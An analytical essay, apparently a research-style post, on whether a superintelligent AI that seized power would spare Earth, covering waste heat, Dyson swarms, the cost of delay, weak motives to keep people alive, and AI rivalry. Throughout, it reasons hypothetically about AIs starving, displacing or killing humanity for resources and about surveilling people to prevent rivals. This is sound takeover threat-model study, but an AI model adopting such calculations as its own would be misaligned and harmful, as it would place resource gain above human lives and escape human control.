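An AI could endanger people before its industry had grown at all. Modern farming depends on diesel, fertiliser, electricity and lorries, and an AI that controlled the economy could put these to other uses. The world's grain stocks would last about four months, so an AI that cut off the food supply to gain a few months' head start could cause a global famine within its first year. It might hold off for as long as it needed human labour. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before the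 economy needed more workers.

An AI that left the food supply alone would eventually run into it anyway. Suppose its industry started at 20 terawatts and ran entirely on solar panels on land, each turning 20 percent of average sunlight into electricity:

| Doublings | Power | Share of Earth's land under panels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 0.4% |
| 5 | 640 terawatts | 12% |
| 7 | 2,560 terawatts | 47% |
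| 8 | 5,120 terawatts | 94% |

After five doublings, the panels would cover slightly more land than all the world's crops do now. They could still fit into deserts, where Bardi expects AIs to put them, and people might hardly notice the loss. Nearly nine-tenths of the land would still be free of panels, but people would have at most three doublings left to act. After those three, there would be almost no land left for farms. Reaching that point would take eight years from the start at one doubling a year, or eight months at one a month.

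An AI could spare the land by using floating panels or nuclear power, though growth on this scale would also heat the planet. It could stop expanding on Earth after four or five doublings and do the rest in space, but it would need a reason to stop, since Earth's resources would still be closer.

For AIs to use up the other planets first, as Hotz imagines, industry in space would have to grow much faster than industry on Earth. Suppose an AI sends a one-megawatt factory to the Moon on the day it takes over the 20-terawatt economy. To catch up before solar panels cover Earth's land, the factory would have to double about 32 times while Earth's industry doubled eight times, which is four times as fast. Steadier sunlight and low gravity might help, but the lack of suppliers would slow it down, at least at first.

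A bigger factory would have less catching up to do, and one running on a gigawatt would need to double a little less than three times as fast as industry on Earth. If its panels weighed as much per kilowatt as those in Forethought's orbital designs, they would weigh about 17,600 tonnes in total. Launching them would take somewhat more than a hundred Starship loads to low orbit, plus the fuel to go on to the Moon. An AI that controlled Earth's industry could probably manage that within a year or two.

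## How expansion could make Earth uninhabitable without targeting it

An AI could leave every farm and city alone and still make Earth uninhabitable. This possibility threatens the last premise of the argument that an AI would leave, which is that its departure would do Earth no harm. Industry on Earth gives off heat, and enough of it would warm the whole planet. A Dyson swarm, a large set of solar collectors around the Sun, would change the light that reaches Earth even if every machine had left the planet. Christiano, commenting under *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought the by-products of fast industrial growth were a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm.

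### Waste heat

Like a satellite, Earth can lose waste heat only by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this rule to work out how much industry could warm a planet like Earth. If the atmosphere otherwise stays the same, raising the mean surface temperature from T₀ to T takes an amount of industrial heat

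Q = S × [(T/T₀)⁴ − 1]

S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 122,000 terawatts (174,000 arrive, but clouds, ice and land reflect 30 percent). T₀ is 288 K, or 15°C. For 10°C of warming, T/T₀ is 1.035 and its fourth power is 1.146. Industry would therefore have to add about 18,000 terawatts, or 14.6 percent of the heat Earth gets from the Sun.

The danger levels in the first three rows of the table come from Balbi and Lingam. The terawatt figures and the number of doublings from today's 20 terawatts are rough estimates from the formula, not published results.

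| Warming | Likely effect | Industrial heat | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast | 10,000 terawatts | 9 |
| 10 K | Dangerous heat stress for people and many animals | 18,000 terawatts | 10 |
| 42 K | Oceans start to escape into space as vapour | 88,000 terawatts | 12 |
| 85 K | Mean surface temperature reaches 100°C | 220,000 terawatts | 13 to 14 |

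Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that Earth would reach boiling point at about 22,000 times today's energy use, one doubling above the figure in the last row. Their starting temperature of about 255 K leaves out greenhouse gases, which make it harder for heat to escape, so the real Earth would boil sooner. If energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, they calculate that Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. If it doubled every year, that would take about fourteen years.

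The formula probably underestimates how much Earth would warm, because it leaves out the ways warming causes more warming. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam say their warming figures are probably too low for similar reasons. Climate scientists' best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, warms Earth by about 3 K once the oceans have finished warming. If industrial heat had the same effect watt for watt, 10 K of warming would take about 7,000 terawatts, or between eight and nine doublings of humanity's current power use.

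Because water vapour traps heat, a hot, very humid atmosphere can send only about 300 watts per square metre into space, however hot the surface becomes. Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight. Another 60, or some 30,000 terawatts in total, might therefore be enough to evaporate the oceans eventually. Industry would release that much heat after its energy use had doubled ten or eleven times, which may be only about two doublings after it had made most places deadly.

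Even at 220,000 terawatts, with none of the heat escaping, it would take about 80 years to heat all the seawater to 100°C and almost 500 more to turn it into steam. People would not survive that long, because the air and the top layer of the sea warm much faster than the deep ocean. Much of a 10 K warming would arrive within several years.

### Where the heat would come from

An AI's energy use heats Earth only if the energy would not have warmed the planet anyway. Burning coal or using nuclear fuel adds heat because the fuel would otherwise have stayed in the ground or the sea. Electricity that an AI generates in space and beams down also adds heat. But a solar panel on the ground collects sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only because it is darker than what it covers.

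Suppose a solar panel covers pale desert sand. The sand reflects 35 percent of sunlight, while the panel reflects 5 percent and turns 20 percent into electricity. For every 20 units of electricity, the desert absorbs 30 more units of energy, or 1.5 units of extra heat per unit of electricity. A nuclear power station releases about three units of heat for the same electricity. A panel on dark soil or open water would add much less heat.

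Solar power would also run out of land after about eight doublings, by which point the darker surface might absorb several thousand extra terawatts. Even if panels covered the seas too, they would generate only about 19,000 terawatts. To go much further, an AI would need nuclear power or power from space. At 18,000 terawatts, Schramski and colleagues' estimate of recoverable nuclear fuel implies that fission could continue for less than a year. Fusion reactors could burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the amount in seawater implies a supply of about 28 million years at that rate. Companies are still trying to build the first commercial fusion plants, so this danger depends on an AI finishing the development of fusion power.

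Overheating also depends on the AI continuing to expand on Earth. Machines on the Moon or around the Sun don't heat Earth directly, so an AI that moved its growth into space early would avoid the problem without trying. If it stopped expanding on Earth after five doublings, waste heat would warm the planet by only about 1 K. An AI that wanted to keep growing on Earth could put a sunshade in space. To cancel 18,000 terawatts of heat, the shade would have to block about 15 percent of Earth's sunlight and cover at least 19 million square kilometres, an area larger than Russia. Past about 122,000 terawatts, between twelve and thirteen doublings, industry would heat Earth more than the Sun does now, and even blocking all the sunlight would not keep the planet at its present temperature.

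### What a Dyson swarm does to Earth

A Dyson swarm could harm Earth even if the AI moved every machine off the planet. Nate Soares writes that the biosphere "will freeze over when the AI wraps the sun in a dyson sphere". Eliezer Yudkowsky instead writes of a hole in the swarm that would let through light "not transformed to infrared", which implies that without the hole Earth would still receive infrared, the invisible radiation that warm objects give off. Either could be right, depending on where the swarm is and what it does with the energy.

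A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun that used all its power for computing would have to radiate heat as fast as it collected light, so the Sun's full output would still pass outwards. The physicist Freeman Dyson made this point in his 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, which suggested that astronomers look for other civilisations by the heat of their enclosed stars. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would still receive about 1,360 watts per square metre facing the swarm, the same as it receives from the Sun today.

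But plants could not use the swarm's radiation. At Mercury's distance, the swarm would be at about 630 K and would radiate most strongly at a wavelength of 4.6 micrometres. Plants need light between about 0.4 and 0.7 micrometres, and less than a ten-billionth of the swarm's radiation would have a wavelength that short. From Earth, the swarm would look like a black disc more than eighty times as wide as the Sun, though people would still feel its heat.

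The temperature is harder to predict. At present most sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, and the atmosphere then slows the escape of infrared from the surface. Infrared from a swarm would meet the same obstacle on its way in. Balbi and Lingam treat the atmosphere as a single layer that absorbs part of the infrared passing through it. Adapting that model to a swarm, and assuming that Earth reflects none of the incoming infrared, gives three rough estimates:

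- If the atmosphere blocks incoming infrared as well as it blocks outgoing infrared, the two effects cancel and the mean surface temperature is about 5°C.
- If all the incoming infrared reaches the ground, it is about 41°C.
- If the atmosphere absorbs all of it, the surface is at about −9°C.

The true figure would probably be closer to the first, since water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb many of the wavelengths the swarm would give off. The figure would fall by about 7 degrees if Earth reflected a tenth of the infrared. Clouds could raise or lower it, and nobody knows how they would behave on a planet with no daylight. For this swarm, though, Yudkowsky's description is better. Earth would be dark and probably colder than now but would not freeze solid.

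Soares is right about a swarm that sends its energy somewhere else. An AI might use lasers to push probes towards other stars, or store energy as antimatter. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, calculates that a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun could in theory divert 97 percent of the Sun's power this way. The swarm would then be at about −113°C, compared with about 117°C if it used the power for computing. A planet just outside it would receive 3 percent of the energy that Earth gets now, and would cool to about −157°C.

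That is the limit set by physics, and ordinary solar cells would fall far short of it. pv magazine reports that a sphere of solar cells at Earth's distance could convert at most 25 percent of the Sun's output. If an AI sent that quarter away and the swarm radiated the rest evenly, Earth's surface would be at about −14°C. Earth would also freeze if the swarm's radiators pointed away from it, or if the AI took the Sun apart, which Soares mentions as another possibility.

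### A swarm beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm farther out than Earth would not block Earth's sunlight, but its inner side would radiate heat back towards the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could let life on Earth continue while keeping solar cells cool enough to work well, and that people would still need to control the planet's temperature. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 K. That is close to the figure of about 130 K that a simple energy balance gives for a sphere just outside Earth's orbit. For a sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, the same calculation gives about 45 K, which would still kill almost all life on Earth.

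Peters also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun that would do much less damage, warming Earth by less than 3 K. It would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance and turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity. Building it would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, roughly as much as Mars contains.

| Swarm | Daylight on Earth | Mean surface temperature |
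|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 15°C |
| Complete, inside Earth's orbit, all energy used for computing | None | About 5°C, possibly −9°C to 41°C |
| The same, with 25% of the energy sent away | None | About −14°C |
| The same, with 97% sent away | None | About −157°C |
| Complete, just outside Earth's orbit | Normal | About 155°C |
| 22% complete, at 2.13 times Earth's distance | Normal | Below 18°C |

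The partial swarm would supply almost 800 billion times the power humanity uses now. If an AI put its collectors in the right place, it could therefore go through about 39 of the 44 doublings between today's power use and the Sun's whole output while doing Earth little harm. But it would have to choose that place over orbits closer to the Sun, where collectors need much less material to supply the same power.

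If the AI built inside Earth's orbit and spread its collectors evenly, the dimming would give people little warning. Earth would lose less than 1 percent of its sunlight during the first 37 doublings. It would lose the rest in fewer than seven more, including half of its original sunlight in the last one. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions the common claim that Dyson swarms would follow within a few years of automated AI research. A much slower build would give people more time to prepare, but the finished swarm would do the same harm.

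### Who could survive

Losing daylight would kill nearly everything on the surface, because almost all food chains begin with plants or algae. Microbes that live on chemicals deep underground would survive. People would not suffocate, since the air holds enough oxygen for thousands of years and would remain a gas even at −157°C. But they would starve once the stored grain ran out, unless they could grow crops under lamps or make food some other way.

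If crops grown under lamps turned 1 percent of the light into food, supplying the 100 watts of food energy each person needs would take 10 kilowatts of light. For eight billion people that is 80 terawatts, four times what the world economy uses today. But 10,000 people would need only 100 megawatts, which a small nuclear power station could supply. A prepared group might live through the darkness without help from the AI, as long as the AI left it alone and its reactor kept running. Nobody has built a shelter like this. The best-known similar project, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, housed eight people for two years in the early 1990s, in full sunlight, and its managers had to pump in oxygen.

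Extreme heat would be harder to survive than cold. A shelter in the cold could stay warm with insulation and spare heat from its reactor, but one on a planet near 100°C would have to continuously pump heat into surroundings hotter than its rooms. If the oceans evaporated completely, the steam would exert about 270 times today's air pressure. If Earth warmed by only 10 K, people in cooler regions or with reliable air conditioning could survive, though many others would die of heat or hunger.

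Destroying the biosphere would therefore kill most people but might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a similar distinction. An AI that only slightly wanted to keep people alive might boil the oceans but keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Those people would survive because the AI wanted to keep them, not because it had left Earth.

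An AI that wanted to keep Earth's surface habitable could limit its industry there and keep its swarm of solar collectors from blocking the daylight. The opening in the swarm would have to be larger than Earth because the Sun is a wide disc. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the opening would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across to leave the whole Sun visible from Earth. A collector orbiting there in the same plane as Earth would cross the opening about every 116 days, and could turn edge-on for the six or seven hours the crossing took. Other collectors farther out could catch most of the light that came through the opening and missed Earth.

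A superintelligence able to build the swarm could easily turn the collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, and it would give up little by doing so. But unless it chose to, the swarm would darken Earth.

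## What it would cost to spare Earth, and whether a weak motive is enough

In the most convincing version of the argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, plentiful resources in space give the AI no motive to spare Earth. They only mean that keeping Earth or its people alive would take such a small share of the AI's eventual resources that even a weak motive could be enough.

Christiano argued for this version in 2023, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Nearly all of that gain would come from speed, and he thought keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He argued that with so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against humans would affect the AI's decision more than the resources would.

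Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached similar figures in 2025. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that preserving Earth would use less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads (minds copied into computers) would use about a trillionth. In the discussion that followed, he said an AI could save people without saving the planet by growing at full speed until it could build shelters, pausing while it moved everyone in, and then carrying on. Keeping Earth intact would mean doing more of the growth in space, which he thought would add less than three years, and probably less than one.

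### The price of a month

Delay costs an AI resources because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That distance, r, shrinks by about one light year each year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small fall in the radius reduces the volume by three times as large a fraction. A delay of t years therefore loses

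share of the reachable universe = 3t/r

One year's delay loses 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. One month's delay loses one part in 66 billion, or about 15 trillionths, which is within Christiano's range. The table shows the formula's results for other delays, including two from earlier calculations that assumed industry doubled every year.

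| Delay | What it might pay for | Share lost, in trillionths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Greenblatt's figure for uploads | 1 |
| 1 month | Moving everyone into shelters | 15 |
| 6 months | Feeding everyone while industry grows | 90 |
| 3 years | Keeping Earth intact, at Greenblatt's upper limit | 550 |
| 24 years | Leaving the human economy alone and starting from a one-megawatt factory | 4,400 |

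The last row is closest to what supporters of the leaving argument imagine, which is an AI that departs with almost nothing and leaves people alone. That AI would still lose less than five billionths of the reachable universe. If its eventual resources were Arnault's $170 billion, the 24 years would cost it about $740 and a month would cost $2.58.

The figure for uploads looks too low. To scan eight billion people in two days, an AI would have to scan 46,000 a second. It could do much of the work while its industry grew, though, and only the time it had to hold back would count as delay. Still, Greenblatt agreed in the discussion that scanning people before they died might delay an AI about as long as moving them into shelters.

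Almost all of an AI's loss from sparing Earth would come at the start. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least a billion trillion stars, so more than 5,000 of them become unreachable every second. An AI that later gave humanity a whole star would lose no more than it would from a delay of a fifth of a millisecond. If it had already accepted a month's delay to save people, it would have little reason to be stingy with them afterwards.

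These results hold for slower probes too. A probe at half the speed of light can reach only half as far, but its range also shrinks half as fast, so the share lost is the same. Other civilisations would increase the loss from delay, because they could take galaxies before the AI arrived. If expanding civilisations started about a billion light years apart on average, the share lost would be about three billionths for a year's delay and about a quarter of a billionth for a month's. Ord also warns that his limits assume the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. Most cosmologists expect this, but some evidence casts doubt on it.

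### An AI in a hurry

The table assumes a patient AI, one that values a galaxy the same no matter when it gets it. If an AI instead discounts the future by 1 percent a year, starting its whole plan a month late makes everything it wants worth 0.08 percent less to it, because everything arrives a month late. That loss is about 55 million times what a patient AI would lose from the same delay.

Even a much lower discount rate would matter. Greenblatt accepts that a very weak motive might fail if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it valued. The loss would reach a millionth at a discount rate of just over a thousandth of a percent a year. Economists who study long-term projects commonly use rates of a few percent.

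Distant galaxies would also be almost worthless to an AI with a 1 percent annual discount rate. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, and at that rate even something 10,000 years away is worth almost nothing. Even if the AI expanded at nearly the speed of light, it would get almost everything it valued in the first thousand years, from a small part of the Milky Way. The other 20 billion galaxies within reach make sparing Earth a small sacrifice only for an AI that is willing to wait for them.

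Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience would also give an AI less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people, because much of the value would be gone before the takeover was complete. This is true of a very impatient AI. But if an AI discounts future rewards by only 1 percent a year, a reward that comes after ten years of scheming keeps more than 90 percent of its value. Such an AI could be patient enough to plan a takeover and still too impatient to wait a month for eight billion people to reach safety.

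### Shares and galaxies

A patient AI that cared slightly about people might also refuse to wait, depending on how it measured what it would lose. One reader of Greenblatt's notes called it a fallacy to assume that such an AI would give people a small share of its resources. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is about twenty galaxies. The reader imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. That shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. The reader concluded that a weak motive would not affect what an AI did unless the AI had some further trait, such as a liking for variety or less and less use for each extra galaxy.

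Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of slight care, in which an AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people even after learning how much it could do with that fraction. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and points out that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader agreed that people often behave like this but doubted that AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, would do the same. Another commenter thought an advanced mind would be especially unlikely to ignore absolute quantities this way, because that would make it worse at many other things.

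Whether the size of space protects Earth depends on what kind of care an AI has for humans. In an earlier example, an AI's score rose by one point each time its resources grew tenfold. A month's delay would lower that score by the same minute fraction of a point whether the AI could reach a thousand galaxies or 20 billion, because the drop depends only on the share of resources lost. If the AI attached even a tiny fixed value to human survival, it would wait.

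An AI that measures its losses in stars would lose at least 15 billion of them in the same month of delay, or about two for every person alive. It would wait only if it valued each human life more than two stars. If the reachable universe were larger, this AI would give up more by sparing Earth, because more stars would move out of reach during each month of delay.

These losses are easy to underestimate. A reader who commented on the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing everyone would lose the AI eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. That many stars become unreachable in less than half an hour, so this AI would not wait even a day to avoid killing everyone, though the reader expected it to slow its expansion for that reason.

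### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Soares thinks developers are unlikely to get even a little care into an AI by accident. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that making an AI care a tiny bit about people, "in the limit of capability, under reflection", is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. In support, he cites the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, and the fragility of value, the claim that a slightly wrong goal can lose nearly everything people wanted from it.

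He told Christiano that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved "facsimile" of humanity, which he counts as killing us. He compares this to people who set out to protect nature and end up changing it, perhaps to stop wild animals from suffering or to suit their own taste. An AI with similar feelings about people might keep something it found more pleasing than people.

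Christiano's case for slight care begins with human behaviour. A trillionth of the world's economic output is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that to protect the environment and avoid the deaths of strangers they hardly care about. He adds that they would also spend it to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. On the same scale, a month's delay would cost humanity $1,500 a year.

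Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI would have many possible reasons to care a little about the civilisation that built it. He said he could see the chance of slight care falling to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent. Yudkowsky has listed about ten things that helped make humans kind, such as trading favours, living among allies and using empathy to predict one another. He takes the length of the list to show that human kindness was a fluke. Christiano concludes instead that if ten separate causes can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have causes of their own, and that AIs in particular learn by imitating people and earn rewards for treating them well.

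The number of causes does support Christiano, although all of his evidence about kindness comes from one species. His reply to the worry about a facsimile is weaker. He says that people who want to help another creature normally notice when it hates the help, and then try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human values to notice that people object to being killed. But it would have to care about what people want, and Soares is right that an AI could easily care only about having something like people around.

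*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, mostly agrees with Christiano. It argues that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt to give an AI good values, might lead the AI to feel about humanity the way people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and required almost no resources. The post also argues that factory farming is a poor guide to how AIs would treat people. Farm animals suffer because people get something from them, whereas an AI with mature technology would have no use for humans and so no reason to treat them badly.

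One commenter objected that humans have treated indigenous peoples and other species badly, and asked why AIs that learned from humans would do better. The post answers that the species now in danger are mostly those that are costly to preserve, or whose decline people find hard to notice and prevent. That explains some extinctions, but people spend billions of dollars a year on conservation and still lose species, so funding does not guarantee that a species survives. Another commenter thought the predicted outcome, in which people survive without power, was fragile, because people would die out if an AI cared slightly less and would get a real say if it cared slightly more.

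One objection is that a takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth and beyond, would mean training had failed too badly to produce even slight care. The reader with the 1,000-point stars argued that if developers managed to make an AI care about humans for their own sake, it would probably not take over in the first place. This reader put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and attributed only about one percentage point of that to values learned in training. Greenblatt, however, thinks a small preference for respecting people's wishes could arise without special effort, as a by-product of companies' work to make their AIs useful.

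Slight care for people probably would not make alignment easy. Another reader asked whether developers could simply amplify that care, but an AI that gave people a billionth of its resources would have to care hundreds of millions of times more before their interests determined most of what it did. Developers could fail completely to amplify its care, and the AI could still give people the billionth.

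### Payment from strangers

Most of the remaining 10 to 15 percent, and much of Greenblatt's optimism, comes from possible trade with beings nobody has met. Aliens might reward an AI for keeping humans alive. Some philosophers also take seriously acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict how the other will reason. Separately, humans themselves might pay the AI.

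In the discussion, Greenblatt roughly estimated a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He put the chance that trade would give them reason to spend that much at about 75 percent, provided they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two chances were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be about 84 percent. Greenblatt says they are linked, which would make the combined chance somewhat lower.

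Someone who gives no weight to trade with strangers is therefore left with about 35 percent, even on Greenblatt's own numbers. Giving it little weight is reasonable because, as one commenter pointed out, the buyers might want different things. Some might pay for free people with their own star, but others might prefer a perfect frozen copy of humanity as it was at the takeover, or a well-kept zoo. An AI that did not yet know who the buyers were might store everyone digitally, since it could sell a stored copy to almost any of them. Greenblatt, however, thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death.

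Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he said that one of the main arguments for cooperation without contact had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely. Nobody can test these claims yet. They also have little to do with the argument that an AI would leave Earth alone because space has more resources, except that abundant space reduces what a buyer would have to offer.

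### How a weak motive could fail

An AI could care enough to give up some resources to keep humans alive and still let them die. For example, if it waited a month to spare them, it could lose most of its share of resources to rivals that didn't wait.

A weak motive could also fail through neglect. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, a billionth of their income is a two-hundredth of a cent. Hardly anyone manages their spending at that scale, because the time spent deciding would be worth more than the money. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never serve extremely small priorities well when those are unrelated to their main work. He thinks a superintelligence running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considers it plausible but unlikely that one would know it slightly wanted people alive and never get round to saving them.

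Timing makes neglect more dangerous. An AI that cared a little about art could wait a million years before acting on that preference. To save the people now alive, it would have to act within the first few years, while its industry was growing fastest and a small mistake could kill them.

Preserving people would also have to compete with the AI's other minor wishes. An AI with 66 billion causes, each using as many resources as a month's delay would lose, could not serve them all. Some of its wishes might concern Earth. The reader with the peaches asked why a weak motive should be to preserve people rather than to make Earth beautiful, fill it with intelligent life or maximise obedience to the law. An AI could pursue any of these in a way that killed everyone. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive would take so few resources that an AI could do it while remaking the planet. That works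 if the AI has both wishes, but one that only wanted Earth to be beautiful might see people as an obstacle.

### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt thinks that if AIs took over, there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a weak motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that such a motive would fail. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so he puts the chance that a weak motive exists and is enough at around 70 percent. He raises this slightly because some AIs might have a much stronger motive or might not want to expand quickly.

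On these figures, there is about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He adds 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction for AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and another 5 for killing during the takeover. In total, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. Averaged over all the outcomes he considers possible, about 50 percent of people die.

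These numbers are judgements from notes that Greenblatt calls low-effort, on a subject he calls very speculative. He later became a little less optimistic and raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to perhaps 35 percent. The result depends heavily on the 85 percent. Using the sceptical reader's 10 to 15 percent instead gives only an 8 to 12 percent chance that a weak motive would exist and be enough.

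Yudkowsky and Soares would put it lower still. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the scenarios in which AI keeps people alive as niche. Christiano thinks they are too confident, but he still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent. He thought those deaths were less likely to come from indifferent AIs killing people for resources than from violence during the takeover, AIs with their own plans for Earth, or, his greatest worry, wars between AIs. Easy access to resources in space would do little to prevent those last three causes.

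### What a weak motive would buy

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts people as alive if an AI uploads them with their consent, or if they would accept the upload after thinking it over, but as dead if it changes them drastically against their will. One reader thought many people, including religious people who hope for an afterlife, would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than death. An AI might also store uploads without ever running them. Greenblatt agrees that this would amount to death, but thinks running them would take so few resources that an AI with any reason to run them would do it.

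*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which people might live extremely well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, with a superintelligence to look after them. They would have no control over the rest and no prospect of ever becoming as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when stars and other sources of energy run out, they would also run out of resources sooner than they would with a larger share. In the discussion of that post, its author described an option that would use even fewer resources. A sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone alive at the takeover die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans at first.

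The weaker an AI's motive, the more likely it is to choose an option that sacrifices fewer resources. Greenblatt's threshold of one ten-billionth would allow a delay of about six and a half months. By his estimates, that would be plenty of time to move people into shelters, but it would not be enough to keep Earth intact if doing so required a full year's delay.

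## Humans as possible rivals and bargaining partners

An AI that left people alone would forgo Earth's resources and also risk facing a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might be unable to threaten the first AI, but a second superintelligence might be able to. He thinks the AI would find it easier to disassemble people than to make everything it built able to withstand whatever they made next. It could monitor them instead, but he sees little reason for it to do so, since they would try to get round the monitoring.

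An indifferent AI would have a much stronger motive to stop humans from building a rival than to take Earth's sunlight or rock. Suppose people left to themselves had a 1 percent chance of building a rival that took a tenth of the first AI's eventual resources. The average loss would be a thousandth of those resources, more than 60 million times what a patient AI would lose by waiting a month. A larger universe doesn't weaken this motive, because a rival could also take more.

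The danger from a second superintelligence would fade with time. If the first AI's industry doubled every year and people needed ten years to build a second superintelligence, that industry would be about a thousand times larger by then. The second could never catch probes that had already left at close to the speed of light. But several companies are developing similar models, so a second superintelligence could arrive within months, before the first had much of a lead. One commenter argued that a superintelligence should worry more about the successors it builds itself, since it would be much better at building them than people are. Another replied that it could have both problems.

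### Guarding people instead of killing them

A commenter in the same discussion replied that an AI would have enough resources to run several superintelligent police for every human. The commenter argued that the police would use little compared with what people need to stay alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The commenter added that they would require no new technology, because the AIs would already be using equally secure machines everywhere else.

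Suppose each person had ten police AIs, each running on a kilowatt, roughly the power of one of today's best AI chips. This is a generous allowance, since the ten together would use a hundred times the power of a human body. For eight billion people, the total would be 80 terawatts, about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

However, 80 terawatts is four times what the human economy uses. An AI that had just taken over could not supply that much, and its industry would have to double between eight and nine times before the police used only 1 percent of its power. In the early years, when a rival would be most dangerous, the AI would have to choose what to guard. It could start with data centres and chip factories, because nobody can build a superintelligence without a lot of computing power.

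Another commenter suggested that the AI could destroy human technology, since "8 billion cavemen" would not build a rival any time soon. The commenter admitted that most people depend on global supply chains to survive, so this might be no better for them than a direct attack.

The reply about police answers Soares's argument only if the AI has some reason to want people alive. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI with even a weak wish to keep people alive would probably accept that, so fear of a rival need not lead it to kill them. An AI with no such wish would guard people only if killing them used more resources or carried more risk. Soares's argument therefore still works for the truly indifferent AI he was writing about.

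An AI that guarded people would not really have left Earth, because its machines would stay there for as long as people could build a rival. The commenter thought the AI could guard people without keeping their technology at a low level or confining them to the solar system. Soares thinks people would be unlikely to survive under such restrictions.

### Races between AIs

Guarding people, feeding them and keeping Earth habitable all take time, and as Christiano noted, even a few days could decide a contest between two AIs. How much a short lead would help depends on how fast the AIs are growing.

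Suppose two equally matched AIs will fight for the whole reachable universe, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry. The table shows what a three-day lead is worth:

| Doubling time | Size advantage | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.6% | 50.1% |
| One month | 7% | 51.7% |
| One week | 35% | 57.4% |

A patient AI with no rivals would lose about 1.5 trillionths of the reachable universe from a three-day delay. In the first row, the same three days change an AI's chance of winning everything by 0.14 percentage points, which is worth almost a billion times as much on average.

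Rivalry between AIs could therefore make Earth's resources worth fighting over again. By an earlier estimate, an AI that controlled the economy and stopped feeding people would reach any given size three to six months sooner. If industry doubled every year, that lead would raise its chance of beating an equal rival from 50 percent to between 54 and 59 percent. If both AIs stopped feeding people, the chances would return to 50 percent and neither would gain from the starvation. Yet each AI would do better by letting people starve, whatever the other did, so the two would face a prisoner's dilemma.

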